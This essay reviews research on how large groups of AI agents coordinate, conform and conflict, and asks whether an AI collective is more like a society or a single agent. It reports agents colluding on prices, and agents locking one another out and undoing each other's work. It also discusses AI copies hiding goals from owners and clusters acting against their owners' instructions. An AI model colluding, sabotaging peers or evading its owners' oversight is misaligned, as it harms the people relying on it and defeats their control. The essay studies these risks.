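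Trammell proposes an experiment to isolate the effect of group size. Researchers would give increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure how far each group gets in a fixed time. Every group would start from the same stock of ideas, so the experiment would separate the effect of crowding from that of ideas getting harder to find. Repeating the test with better coordination software would show how fast the ceiling on a group's output can rise.

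## How large populations of AI agents agree, adjust and conflict

A million AI researchers would have to agree on many small matters, such as what to call a file or which units to use. Often any answer will do as long as everyone uses the same one. The eight agents that never agreed when to round their numbers failed to do this. Several research groups have tested whether agents working together without an orchestrator agree, whether they adjust when conditions change, and what they do when their goals conflict.

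### Following the majority

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, tested the simplest case, a choice between two meaningless options. Half the agents start with one option and half with the other. A program then picks an agent at random, shows it a list of all the others with their current choices, and prompts it to choose an option. The agent has no memory of earlier turns and is not instructed to agree with anyone. The options have names like "k" and "z" because models are strongly biased toward some words, such as "yes".

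Groups of 50 agents running GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus became unanimous in all 20 runs, within about ten choices per agent. Groups running GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never became unanimous.

Nearly all the models followed the same curve. Let m be an option's lead as a share of the group, so that m is 0.2 when 60% support it and 40% oppose it. An agent chooses that option with probability

P = ½ · (1 + tanh(βm))

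Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and β is the "majority force", which measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. Physicists use the same formula for magnets, in which atoms tend to line up with the atoms around them.

| Chance that an agent chooses an option | 60% of the others support it | 90% support it | All support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
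| β = 1 | 60% | 83% | 88% |
| β = 2 | 69% | 96% | 98.2% |
| β = 3 | 77% | 99.2% | 99.8% |

When β is 1, an option with 60% support attracts about 60% of new choices, so its lead does not grow. When β is higher, small leads grow into large ones. But even an agent with β = 2 that sees everyone else agree will choose the other option 1.8% of the time. At any moment, a group of 50 such agents then has about one dissenter and a group of 1,000 has about 18. In general the number of dissenters is roughly N·e^(−2β), where N is the size of the group, and it falls below one when

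β > ½ · ln N

De Marzo and colleagues find the same threshold with a more formal method, and put it at about 2 for a group of 50 and about 3.5 for a group of 1,000. Above the threshold, even large groups become unanimous quickly, but below it the time they need grows exponentially with their size, so in practice a large group never becomes unanimous.

Larger groups therefore need a stronger majority force, but for most models the force weakens as the list of other agents gets longer. The models counted items about equally well in short and long lists, so miscounting does not seem to be the reason. At the critical size, the force equals the minimum needed for agreement, and groups larger than this fail to agree.

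| Model | Critical size |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | About 30 |
| GPT-4o | About 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | About 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above 1,000 |

In one simulation, 150 Llama agents could not agree, so the program split them into groups according to their choices and let each group try again. It kept splitting the groups until they were small enough to agree. One group of 25 agents agreed quickly.

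The evidence for the largest groups is thin. The study ran GPT-4 Turbo with 1,000 agents only once. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's critical size is unknown because the majority force was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. *Science Advances* published a new version of the study in 2026, and ScienceAlert's report on it gives the same critical sizes.

Critical size rose roughly exponentially with a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The relationship is loose, since GPT-4o is newer than GPT-4 Turbo but its critical size is less than a tenth as large. All the models date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may have quite different critical sizes.

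### The comparison with Dunbar's number

De Marzo and colleagues compare these sizes with Dunbar's number, a limit on the size of human groups that the anthropologist Robin Dunbar proposed in the 1990s. Dunbar found that primate species with a relatively larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain, live in larger groups. Extrapolating this relationship to humans gave a limit of about 150 people, though De Marzo and colleagues use 200. By their figure, groups of GPT-4 Turbo agents can be five times as large as informal human groups.

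The human figure is doubtful. Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021), in *'Dunbar's number' deconstructed*, repeated the calculation with more data and several statistical methods. Their estimates ranged from 16 to 109 people, with 95% intervals that together ran from 2 to 520. They also pointed out that a regression line like this predicts the average size of a group, not the maximum.

Dunbar (2024), in *The social brain hypothesis*, maintains that the link between brain size and group size is extremely robust. *Structure and function in human and primate social networks* lists measurements of people's personal networks, from Christmas card lists to phone calls, which average about 154 people. These measurements support 150 as a typical number of contacts but do not establish that the brain sets the limit.

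Even an exact figure for Dunbar's number would measure something different from what the agents do. Dunbar's number concerns relationships, which take time and memory to maintain, while the agents only read a list of votes. Thousands of people could probably follow a majority too, if each saw a running count. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that AI agents can form larger societies than people can.

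### The naming game

An agent that reads everyone's choices has more to read as the group grows. In the naming game, a standard model of how conventions arise, each agent instead interacts with one partner at a time. A program pairs agents at random, and each picks a name from a list without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they do not, and then each learns what the other picked. Agents remember only their last five games. They do not know that they belong to a larger group, and they get no reward for reaching a name that everyone shares.

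Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had groups of 24 agents play this game with ten letters as names. With three of the four models, the whole group was using one letter by the fifteenth round. Groups of Llama 2 agents, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of 200 also settled on one letter.

Groups settled on some letters far more often than others, even when single agents had no initial preference. Choosing between Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents picked M 50.8% of the time in their first game, which is statistically indistinguishable from half. After one game, they almost always kept a letter that had matched and dropped one that had not. A preference for M appeared after two failures. An agent that had played M and then Q without a match returned to M 85% of the time, but one that had played Q and then M returned to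 Q only 45% of the time. Testing a single agent with no history would not reveal this preference. It made M slightly more common by the third game, so agents met M more often, and each match made them more likely to use it again.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied how such preferences depend on group size. Running thousands of language models for many rounds is expensive, so they used simulations for large groups. This was possible because an agent that chooses between two words and remembers five games can have only 1,365 histories. They recorded how likely each of four models was to pick each word after every history, then simulated groups that followed those probabilities. The largest had a million agents, according to Quadir in the university's summary. In small groups, the simulations closely matched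 games between real models.

The groups' preferences often differed from those their members started with. Some groups amplified a preference that single agents already had. Others formed a new one. Single agents of all four models treated "her" and "his" almost identically, but groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his". Groups could also reverse a preference, as when single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay" but groups of six or more settled on "gay".

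Larger groups made more predictable choices. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", groups of three settled on "African" 60% of the time, groups of ten 72%, groups of 100 98%, and groups of 1,000 practically always. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two, for Llama agents choosing between "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for Qwen agents choosing between "Black" and "White".

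A few lucky matches at the start can decide which word a small group adopts, but as groups grow, luck averages out and a slight bias toward one word decides the result. If each agent has a 55% chance of picking a certain word, that word starts with a majority in 69% of groups of 25 and 99.9% of groups of 1,001. Condorcet's jury theorem uses the same arithmetic, but it assumes that one option is correct, whereas here neither word is better than the other.

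Large groups were not always predictable, because large Llama groups often failed to agree on "old" or "young" and on "less" or "more". Still, most large groups in the naming game agreed, while large groups of most models in the majority experiment did not. One likely reason is that each agent in the majority experiment reads a list that grows with the group, whereas an agent in the naming game uses its last five games whatever the group's size. In the time-budget model, too, the limit on size disappeared when each member dealt with a fixed number of colleagues. The naming game also rewards matches, and Flint and colleagues counted a group as agreed when 98% of recent games succeeded, which is easier to reach than unanimity.

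Ashery and colleagues let groups of AI agents settle on one of two letters as a convention, then added agents that always played the other. In similar experiments with people, about 25% of the group had to be committed to the new convention before everyone switched. Among the AI groups, the share needed ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and the letter the group had started with. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter even without committed agents.

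### Agreeing and being right

Agreement is enough for a group to succeed when its options are equally good, but when some are better than others, following the majority can trap the group in a choice that its members would normally reject.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the majority experiment with nine models and 100 pairs of real positions, such as renewable energy against fossil fuels. They added a term, h, for the model's own preference:

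P = ½ · (1 + tanh(β(m + h)))

Suppose β is 3 and h is 0.2. If the others are evenly divided, an agent chooses its preferred position 77% of the time. If they all oppose that position, it does so less than 1% of the time. A group that starts evenly divided will therefore move to the preferred position, but one that starts almost unanimously against it will remain opposed.

Groups of 50 Gemma 3 agents chose between classifying people by the gender they identify with and by biological sex. Groups that started evenly split always settled on self-identification, but when 90% of agents started out favoring biological sex, virtually every group stayed with it. On energy, groups moved to renewables whatever the starting split. By the study's estimate, groups can get stuck on the starting majority's position for more than 60% of the pairs of opposing positions with Gemma 3, 60% with Gemini and 30%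 with ChatGPT.

A group can also get stuck in a position it adopted under temporary pressure. On the gender question, the researchers added 35 agents that always supported classification by biological sex. The group changed sides and did not change back after those agents left. No agent remembered the episode, but the list of current votes preserved its effect. The paper warns that small numbers of hostile agents can cause this kind of lasting shift, though 35 is a large number to add to a group of 50.

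"Misalignment" in the titles of both studies means that a group departs from what its members prefer or from what it would choose after an even start, not that the group is wrong. Tests with a correct answer are better evidence of whether a group is wrong. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes a test in which models judged which of two lines matched a third. The models were always right when they answered alone, but began to give the wrong answer when told that others had chosen it. They conformed more when the others were described as scientists or judges than as children or chatbots.

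Groups can also make mistakes by ignoring what only one member knows. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), four Claude agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, and each agent also knew something the others did not. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of cases, but groups of the other models did so in only 17% to 36%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

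Unanimous agreement among 1,000 agents is poor evidence that they are right, especially if they are copies of one model, because the copies are equivalent to far fewer than 1,000 independent voters.

### Agents that share work

The agents in the voting and naming experiments only had to choose, were copies of a single model, and remembered five games at most. De Marzo told Dolan that adding goals or rewards would probably make coordination easier, but that following a majority involves no division of labour. The AI Village, a public project that the nonprofit Sage started in 2025, is closer to ordinary work. Agents from several companies share a group chat, have their own computers and pursue goals such as raising money for charity. But it began with only four agents, so it is not a test of a large population.

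Anthropic gave larger groups of Claude agents, from 10 to 80 at a time, 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game using a discussion forum and a shared code repository. As the groups grew, the share of proposed changes that made it into the game fell, most steeply for the two oldest models. Eighty Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980 changes but resolved few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only agents running Sonnet 5, the newest model in the test, both shared files and got their changes accepted.

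Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. All the games were bad, so a high share of accepted changes indicates smooth cooperation, not useful output.

A search for security flaws in 15 open-source programs suited a large group better, because an agent that missed a flaw did not spoil another's work. Forty-five agents with a shared forum found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. The group found about three times as many flaws per token, but the separate agents were restricted to the core of each program. When Anthropic counted only flaws found there, the two methods were about equally efficient. The methods found mostly different flaws, with 12 in common, so using both would find more than either alone.

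Copies of one model also make the same choice when different choices would work better. In an early version of the game project, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate lines of work the same name. In another test, agents shared a computer system that could run only a limited number of jobs. Each agent kept repeating its requests to get ahead, and in one run the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests. Repeating requests gives a small advantage to one person doing it alone, but hardly any work gets done when every agent does it.

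Agents can also cooperate in ways that harm others. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods with identical costs, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they could exchange private messages, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without messages, they matched one another's public prices to the penny. The agreements are clear evidence of collusion, but the matching is weaker evidence, because competition also pushes sellers with equal costs towards the same price. Distinguishing collusion from competition would require knowing how far the price stayed above cost, which Anthropic does not report.

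Incompatible instructions led to open conflict. Three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew at first about the others. Each soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose, and they began to undo one another's work and block one another's access. With Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked out the others. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, in most runs the conflict ended by force or did not end. All three agents were following their instructions, so whoever gave them contradictory instructions was partly at fault, though a human team would probably have asked its manager sooner.

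### A town where prices hardly moved

In Hayek's account of a market, people adjust to a shortage of tin without knowing its cause because the price rises, but somebody has to raise the price. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) simulated a town where 100 agents worked shifts and bought food, and some owned businesses. They compared two-week runs with few tourists to runs with 12 times as many.

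| | Few tourists | Many tourists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrivals per hour | 0.5 | 6 | 12 |
| Business revenue (Nepalese rupees) | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.6 |
| Businesses that sold something | 304 | 458 | 1.5 |
| Total wages (Nepalese rupees) | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |
| Menu items with a changed price | 0.27% | 0.32% | – |

Revenue rose more than fourfold, but wages and prices barely moved, so wages' share of revenue fell from 90% to 20%. Twenty agents who received a grant of 5,000 rupees directly still held 97% of it 13 days later, whereas people typically spend between a fifth and a half of a windfall.

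The design explains part of the result. The menus started with fixed prices, and nothing prompted owners to review them. Agents used the tool for changing prices only about 18 times in 28,000 actions. In Anthropic's pricing game, where their only task was to set a price, agents changed prices readily. Many human employers would also leave wages unchanged over a period as short as two weeks.

The length of a run affects the results. In longer runs of the same town, the share of agents who had moved to a different fifth of the wealth ranking rose from 21% after two weeks to 45% after 12 weeks. Regmi and colleagues did not vary the number of tourists in these runs, so nobody knows whether wages would eventually have caught up.

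The agents were also slow to learn from failure. Their invitations to talk failed about 97% of the time, mostly because the researchers had set the software to limit the number of conversations. In one run agents received the error message about this limit 3,894 times. They could have stopped sending invitations, but they did not measurably shift to other actions.

The choice of model mattered more than memory. Replacing Qwen with the open model gpt-oss-20b lowered median wealth by 23% and changed every other outcome measured. Removing the agents' tools for storing and searching memories had no detectable effect on the economy, but the test used only six matched pairs of runs and could have missed an effect.

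Market rules can work better when the agents learn from them. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes agents that bid for the chance to act on a problem and earn or lose virtual money depending on what they contribute. These agents have to bid before they can do anything, whereas an owner in the simulated town could ignore prices for two weeks and still do business. In several tasks, groups of limited agents outperformed a more powerful system working alone.

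## Whether a large AI collective is more like a society or a single agent

A large collection of AI systems could behave like a single agent, as a company with 10,000 employees does when it signs a contract or changes its plans. It could also be more like 10,000 people walking through the same city, who cannot do either of those things together. Which one it resembles affects how well its members would work together and how hard it would be for anyone else to control.

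### When many members count as one agent

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Christian List counts something as an agent if it has beliefs about how things are, goals for how they should be, and the ability to act on both. Some firms meet these conditions. Economists explain what a firm does by assuming that it pursues profit, and List thinks a profit-maximising firm may fit the textbook picture of a self-interested rational agent better than any human does. Workers who strike together are not a group agent in this sense, because only the individual workers are agents.

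Members of a group agent can disagree bitterly. A company with a divided board is still a single agent if nobody can explain what the company does without treating it as one. A group agent can also be bad at pursuing its goals. A comment on AI Impacts' page about human organisations observes that a company's share price often jumps when it corrects a mistake that investors had noticed years before, such as keeping a bad chief executive.

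Whether a group is an agent affects who can be held responsible for harm. In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, but the courts did not hold anyone as responsible as the harm seemed to warrant. List argues that treating the company itself as responsible would have closed this gap in responsibility, and that autonomous AI systems could leave similar gaps.

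A collection of AI systems is more like a single agent if its members pursue the same goals, share what they learn, and make joint decisions that are consistent with one another. Those decisions can be inconsistent even when the members share their goals and reason well.

### How sensible members can form an inconsistent group

*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) uses an example from legal scholars in which three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Under the law, he is liable only if the contract was valid (p) and he broke it (q).

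| | p: the contract was valid | q: he broke it | p and q: he is liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

In the discursive dilemma, a group can reach inconsistent conclusions even though each member is consistent. A court, for example, may hold that a contract was valid, that the defendant broke it, and that he is not liable. A group can even contradict all of its members. Suppose three employees vote on giving up a pay rise to buy safety equipment. Majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the equipment would work and that they can bear the loss. These premises support the purchase, yet all three oppose it because each rejects a different premise.

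List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No rule can guarantee complete and consistent group judgments if it lets each member hold any consistent set of views, gives all members equal weight, and settles every question by the same method, using only the votes on that question.

Larger groups can be more exposed to the dilemma. Suppose each member has a 60% chance of accepting p and, independently, a 60% chance of accepting q, so a 36% chance of accepting both. A group of three then contradicts itself 12% of the time. A group of 101 does so about 96% of the time, because it nearly always has a majority for p and a majority for q, but almost never a majority for both together.

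Groups can avoid the contradiction by giving up one of the requirements. The court could vote only on p and q and deduce the verdict, which would make the defendant liable even though two of the three judges think he is not. It could let one judge decide. It could also require a majority of more than two thirds, which rules out contradictions when there are three connected questions. But no view in the table has that much support, so the court would decide nothing.

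Identical AI copies that answer every question alike never face this dilemma, because the majority view is the view of each copy. Their similarity makes their decisions consistent, but it also makes their agreement weak evidence. A team of different models can gain more from voting, but it needs a rule for which votes take priority. An orchestrator that makes all the decisions avoids the problem, as a court with a single judge does.

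### Why people hold back in groups

Groups of people also fall short of acting as one agent because their members have their own interests. In 1972 Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz described two men lifting cargo into a truck. Nobody can tell from the loaded truck how hard each man worked, so each is tempted to leave more of the work to the other. Alchian and Demsetz concluded that a firm needs someone to monitor the others, and that this person will do it well if he keeps whatever remains after paying them.

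The temptation grows with the size of the group. Suppose that a member who makes effort e adds e units to the team's output, at a personal cost of e²/2. The team as a whole gains most if everyone chooses e = 1. But a member who receives only 1/n of the output gains

e/n − e²/2

from that effort, which is highest at e = 1/n. Ten partners each make a tenth of the best effort and together produce one unit instead of ten. Each ends up with a net gain of 0.095 units, although all of them could have had 0.5.

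Border's *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of notes on this kind of model, assumes that pay can depend only on total output and that the members' shares must add up to exactly that output. Holmstrom's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) showed that an outside owner can help by removing the second restriction. For example, the owner could pay each of the ten partners one unit if the team produces all ten units, and nothing otherwise. A partner who slacks off then saves at most 0.5 units of effort but loses one unit of pay. The partners could not easily enforce this rule themselves, because if output fell slightly short they would rather share it than throw it away.

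Even when a group has an owner, slacking is harder to detect in a larger group. Rasmusen and Zenger (1990) found in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts* that small teams can have more efficient incentive contracts than large ones when the employer observes only their joint output. If each person's output varies at random by about one unit, the total for 100 people varies by about ten, so the employer can't easily tell whether a one-unit shortfall comes from slacking or chance.

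People also know things that their colleagues do not, and can share this knowledge only as fast as they can speak, write, listen and read. Even an unselfish employee may therefore make a decision that a better-informed colleague would have opposed.

### Whether the same causes apply to AI copies

Copies of an AI model are not paid and do not get tired. If every copy values the team's total output instead of its own share, the factor 1/n disappears from the calculation and each copy makes the effort that is best for the team, whatever the team's size. But copying a model does not guarantee this. Two copies can have the same goal and still conflict, for example if each wants its own job to run first. The agents that flooded a shared computer system with requests in Anthropic's experiments had this kind of conflict.

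Training can bring back a form of the monitoring problem. Ngo (2020), in *AGIs as collectives*, describes how this can happen when developers reward each agent for the whole team's result. An agent that starts to learn a new skill may at first get in its colleagues' way, so the team's reward falls and the agent learns to stop trying. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI system that can do any intellectual task people can.)

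Copies start with the same training, as Trammell points out, so private knowledge is a smaller problem for them, at least at first. A new copy can also take over the original's notes and conversation history.

The hardware used to train an AI could later run very many copies of it. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, a LessWrong post, uses the example of the 24,000 processors Meta used to train a Llama model. If each processor can produce 2,000 tokens a second and each copy needs 40, the processors can run 1.2 million copies at once. The post suggests that about a million copies of a human-level AI could together amount to a superintelligence.

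Commenters on *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* disagree about whether copies of an AI model would stay alike. One argues that a model trained only on genomes will predict genetic sequences better than an equally large model also trained on computer code, so specialised copies would be more useful than identical ones. But training a model on a new task often makes it worse at its old ones, and nobody can simply combine a million separately trained copies into one model that is good at everything.

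Another commenter answers that the copies could keep updating one another. While working, millions of them would send a few kilobytes of text to a central computer whenever they met something new or difficult. The computer would train on these cases and send back small updates, so almost every copy would be at most a few hours out of date. The proposal is plausible because developers already train one model on thousands of processors that share updates. However, it would work best for copies that do similar jobs, because copies trained for very different work could not share all their updates. The commenters offer no experiment showing how quickly the copies would diverge.

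Copies might also communicate faster than people do, by passing their internal numerical states directly to one another instead of writing messages. But faster messages would not increase how much a recipient can take in. If each of a million copies sends a coordinator a 100-token report, the reports total 100 million tokens. A coordinator with a context window of a million tokens can hold only 1% of them at a time. Summaries would solve this problem but leave out details, and extra coordinators would have to coordinate with one another.

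AI copies don't need wages, but each one needs its own working memory for its task. A commenter on the LessWrong post estimates that a million copies of a model with 100 trillion parameters would need about 10 million processors, even if each copy's working memory were only 1% of the model's size. Because the supply of processors is limited, someone has to decide which copies run, and copies that care about their own tasks have a reason to compete for processors.

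### Positions on what such a collective would be

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) popularised the idea of a collective superintelligence. *Collective superintelligence*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines it as a system of many smaller intellects that vastly outperforms any current cognitive system in many general domains. The standard is high because existing companies and scientific communities count as cognitive systems. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the book, adds that such a system is especially good at tasks that divide into parallel parts. The definition is about performance, so both a unified organisation and a market full of rivals could meet it.

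*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) argues that copies of an emulation (a software model of a particular human brain) could become far more unified than any human organisation. The owner could save an emulation when it was rested and alert, start a copy for each short task, and delete the copy when the task was done. This might multiply productivity severalfold. It would also keep the copies' goals the same, since none would run long enough for its values to change.

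Most people would object to being deleted, so Shulman expects competition to favor "superorganisms", groups of related copies that willingly sacrifice themselves for shared aims. If emulations compete until their wages barely cover the cost of running them, a group with even a modest advantage can outbid the others for computers. In a later talk, Shulman applied the same argument to AI software in general.

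A superorganism could also be more dangerous than a society of individuals. Shulman imagines a country that could destroy a rival by striking first but would lose 90% of its own population to retaliation. Each ordinary citizen would face a 90% chance of death. A superorganism could replace the lost copies from saved versions, so the loss would matter much less to it.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, the economist Robin Hanson replies that evolution and human organisations have produced strong loyalty in small groups but much less in large ones, which suggests that keeping values the same across a large system is difficult. Even members with identical values may coordinate badly. Hanson adds that if every worker is a short-lived copy of one original, the group may innovate poorly. Copies that adapt to different tasks learn different things and may be hard to merge into one mind.

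Hanson thinks property rights, contracts and trade would bring most of the benefits that Shulman expects from shared values. An emulation could accept the terms of its life, including when it will end, before anyone creates it. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes such a society. Owners in it usually copy whole teams at a time and delete most copies after a short task, but the emulations still work for wages, which are close to subsistence.

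Shulman and Hanson thus both expect large numbers of temporary copies and disagree mainly about how hard it is to keep their goals aligned. Current AI agents provide some support for both views. An orchestrator can start a subagent for one task and shut it down afterwards without paying it or overcoming any reluctance, so one problem that would arise with human emulations is minor. But the agents' goals come partly from their instructions, so copies of the same model can still conflict. When Anthropic told three copies to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, they fought.

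In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) imagines a company that has replaced all its workers with AI. In the main example, copies of an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replace all 30,000 middle managers. A central "mega-Sundar" keeps sending out specialised copies and absorbing what they learn. Patel thinks employees of such a firm would no longer pursue aims that differ from the company's, and that the firm would look like a unified intelligence from outside. He is only 25% sure that such firms will work roughly this way.

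The essay does not predict that one such firm would take over the economy. A firm can plan efficiently and still plan the wrong things, so it needs profits and losses to reveal its mistakes. Its shareholders would also have more trouble supervising it, because the AI managers would know everything about the business and the shareholders almost nothing. This is a serious problem for the claim that the firm would be unified, because copying one manager 30,000 times removes only the conflict among managers. If the original's goals differ from the owners', so do those of all the copies, and none of them has a reason to report the others.

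Ngo expects a collective of AI systems to be less goal-directed than a single system of the same overall ability, because its members may have different goals. Unlike the parts of a single system, each member is generally intelligent and can do many jobs. Ngo also suggests that competition among the members could push the group towards harmful behaviour. Similarly, competing human companies may be more dangerous to chimpanzees than one company would be, even though no company aims to harm chimpanzees.

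Others expect general ability to come from specialists. K. Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that superintelligent abilities were more likely to come from many AI services, each with a limited task, than from one all-purpose agent. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues develop this idea into the patchwork AGI hypothesis. They argue that the best general model will often cost too much for ordinary work, so cheaper specialists will remain in use and pass tasks to one another. Together, these specialists might be able to do everything people do before any one of them can.

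Such a system might have no clear starting date. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for networks that regularly solve problems none of their members could solve alone, across a wide range of subjects. The change could also come suddenly, if someone introduced an orchestrator that was much better at matching tasks to agents. Tomašev and colleagues leave open whether the network would be a market or a group agent like a firm, and they expect both kinds to exist.

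*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) takes the strongest position in favour of the society view. It calls the idea of one titanic mind "almost certainly wrong" and predicts that intelligence will grow like a city. It argues that earlier leaps in intelligence came more from new ways of connecting minds, such as language and writing, than from better individual brains. It also cites experiments on reasoning models, which write out their thinking before answering. These models simulate debates between points of view, and strengthening the debates made the models more accurate on hard problems.

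The experiments are weak evidence about whether separate systems will form a society, because all the voices in such a debate come from one model and contribute to one answer. Similarly, a person who argues with herself before deciding is still one person. Evans and colleagues also mention that agents can split into copies, give them subtasks and recombine the results. Patel cites almost the same ability as a reason to expect something like a single mind.

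A society differs from a single agent in that some of its members can refuse to go along with others. Evans and colleagues want people to deliberately build this ability into AI systems. Their model is a courtroom, where judges, lawyers and juries have fixed roles regardless of who fills them. In one of their examples, a government labour department uses an AI system to check a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination. Their proposal does not show that AI systems will organise themselves this way.

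### Three cases

Copies that work for one owner are most like a firm with unusually loyal employees. If the owner updates them together and can replace any copy whose goals have changed, they may be closer to a single organism than any human firm is. Copies hiding information from one another, or continuing to fight after learning they have the same owner, would be evidence against this comparison. In Anthropic's test with contradictory instructions, newer agents were more likely to make peace than older ones, so the comparison may fit newer models better.

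A comment on Ngo's essay proposes another test, in which we imagine cutting every cable between two halves of the system. If each half could still pursue goals on its own, it makes sense to count them as two agents. But two offices of a well-run company would also keep working for a while if cut off from each other, so the test shows whether the halves can act separately, not whether they normally do.

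A group of agents that belong to many owners and trade with one another is most like a market. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) classifies such markets by whether someone designed them or they arose spontaneously, and by how freely they connect to the human economy. A spontaneous market with no barriers would be AI agents taking part in the existing economy. Each agent would have its owner's interests to protect, and prices would carry much of the information.

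However, separate owners may use the same model. A buyer and a seller could each send a copy to negotiate, and the copies might reason so similarly that they reach an understanding neither owner wants. The market comparison would be doubtful if agents regularly bargained less hard against copies of their own model than against other models of equal ability. Similar prices alone would not be enough to show this, as in Anthropic's pricing game.

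The third case is a mixture, in which a few companies or governments each run many copies and deal with one another. This resembles an economy of large firms or a world of states. Each group might behave like one agent while all of them together remained a society. Coase's reasoning about firms suggests that the groups would grow if AI reduced the cost of internal management more than the cost of outside trade.

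Rival groups might also find new ways to enforce agreements. Shulman describes two countries that distrust each other but want to ban a dangerous technology. Each could contribute copies to joint inspection teams, and any inspector could warn the outside world of a violation. Regularly resetting the inspectors to a saved state would stop them from carrying military secrets home. If enough groups joined such arrangements, they could end up under a single authority, which Bostrom calls a singleton.

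Records of which agents exchange information could help distinguish these outcomes. Tomašev and colleagues propose watching for stable clusters of agents that communicate heavily. If the clusters match the boundaries between owners, the comparison with firms or states holds. If agents in different companies form a lasting cluster that acts against their owners' instructions, ownership no longer marks the boundaries between agents.
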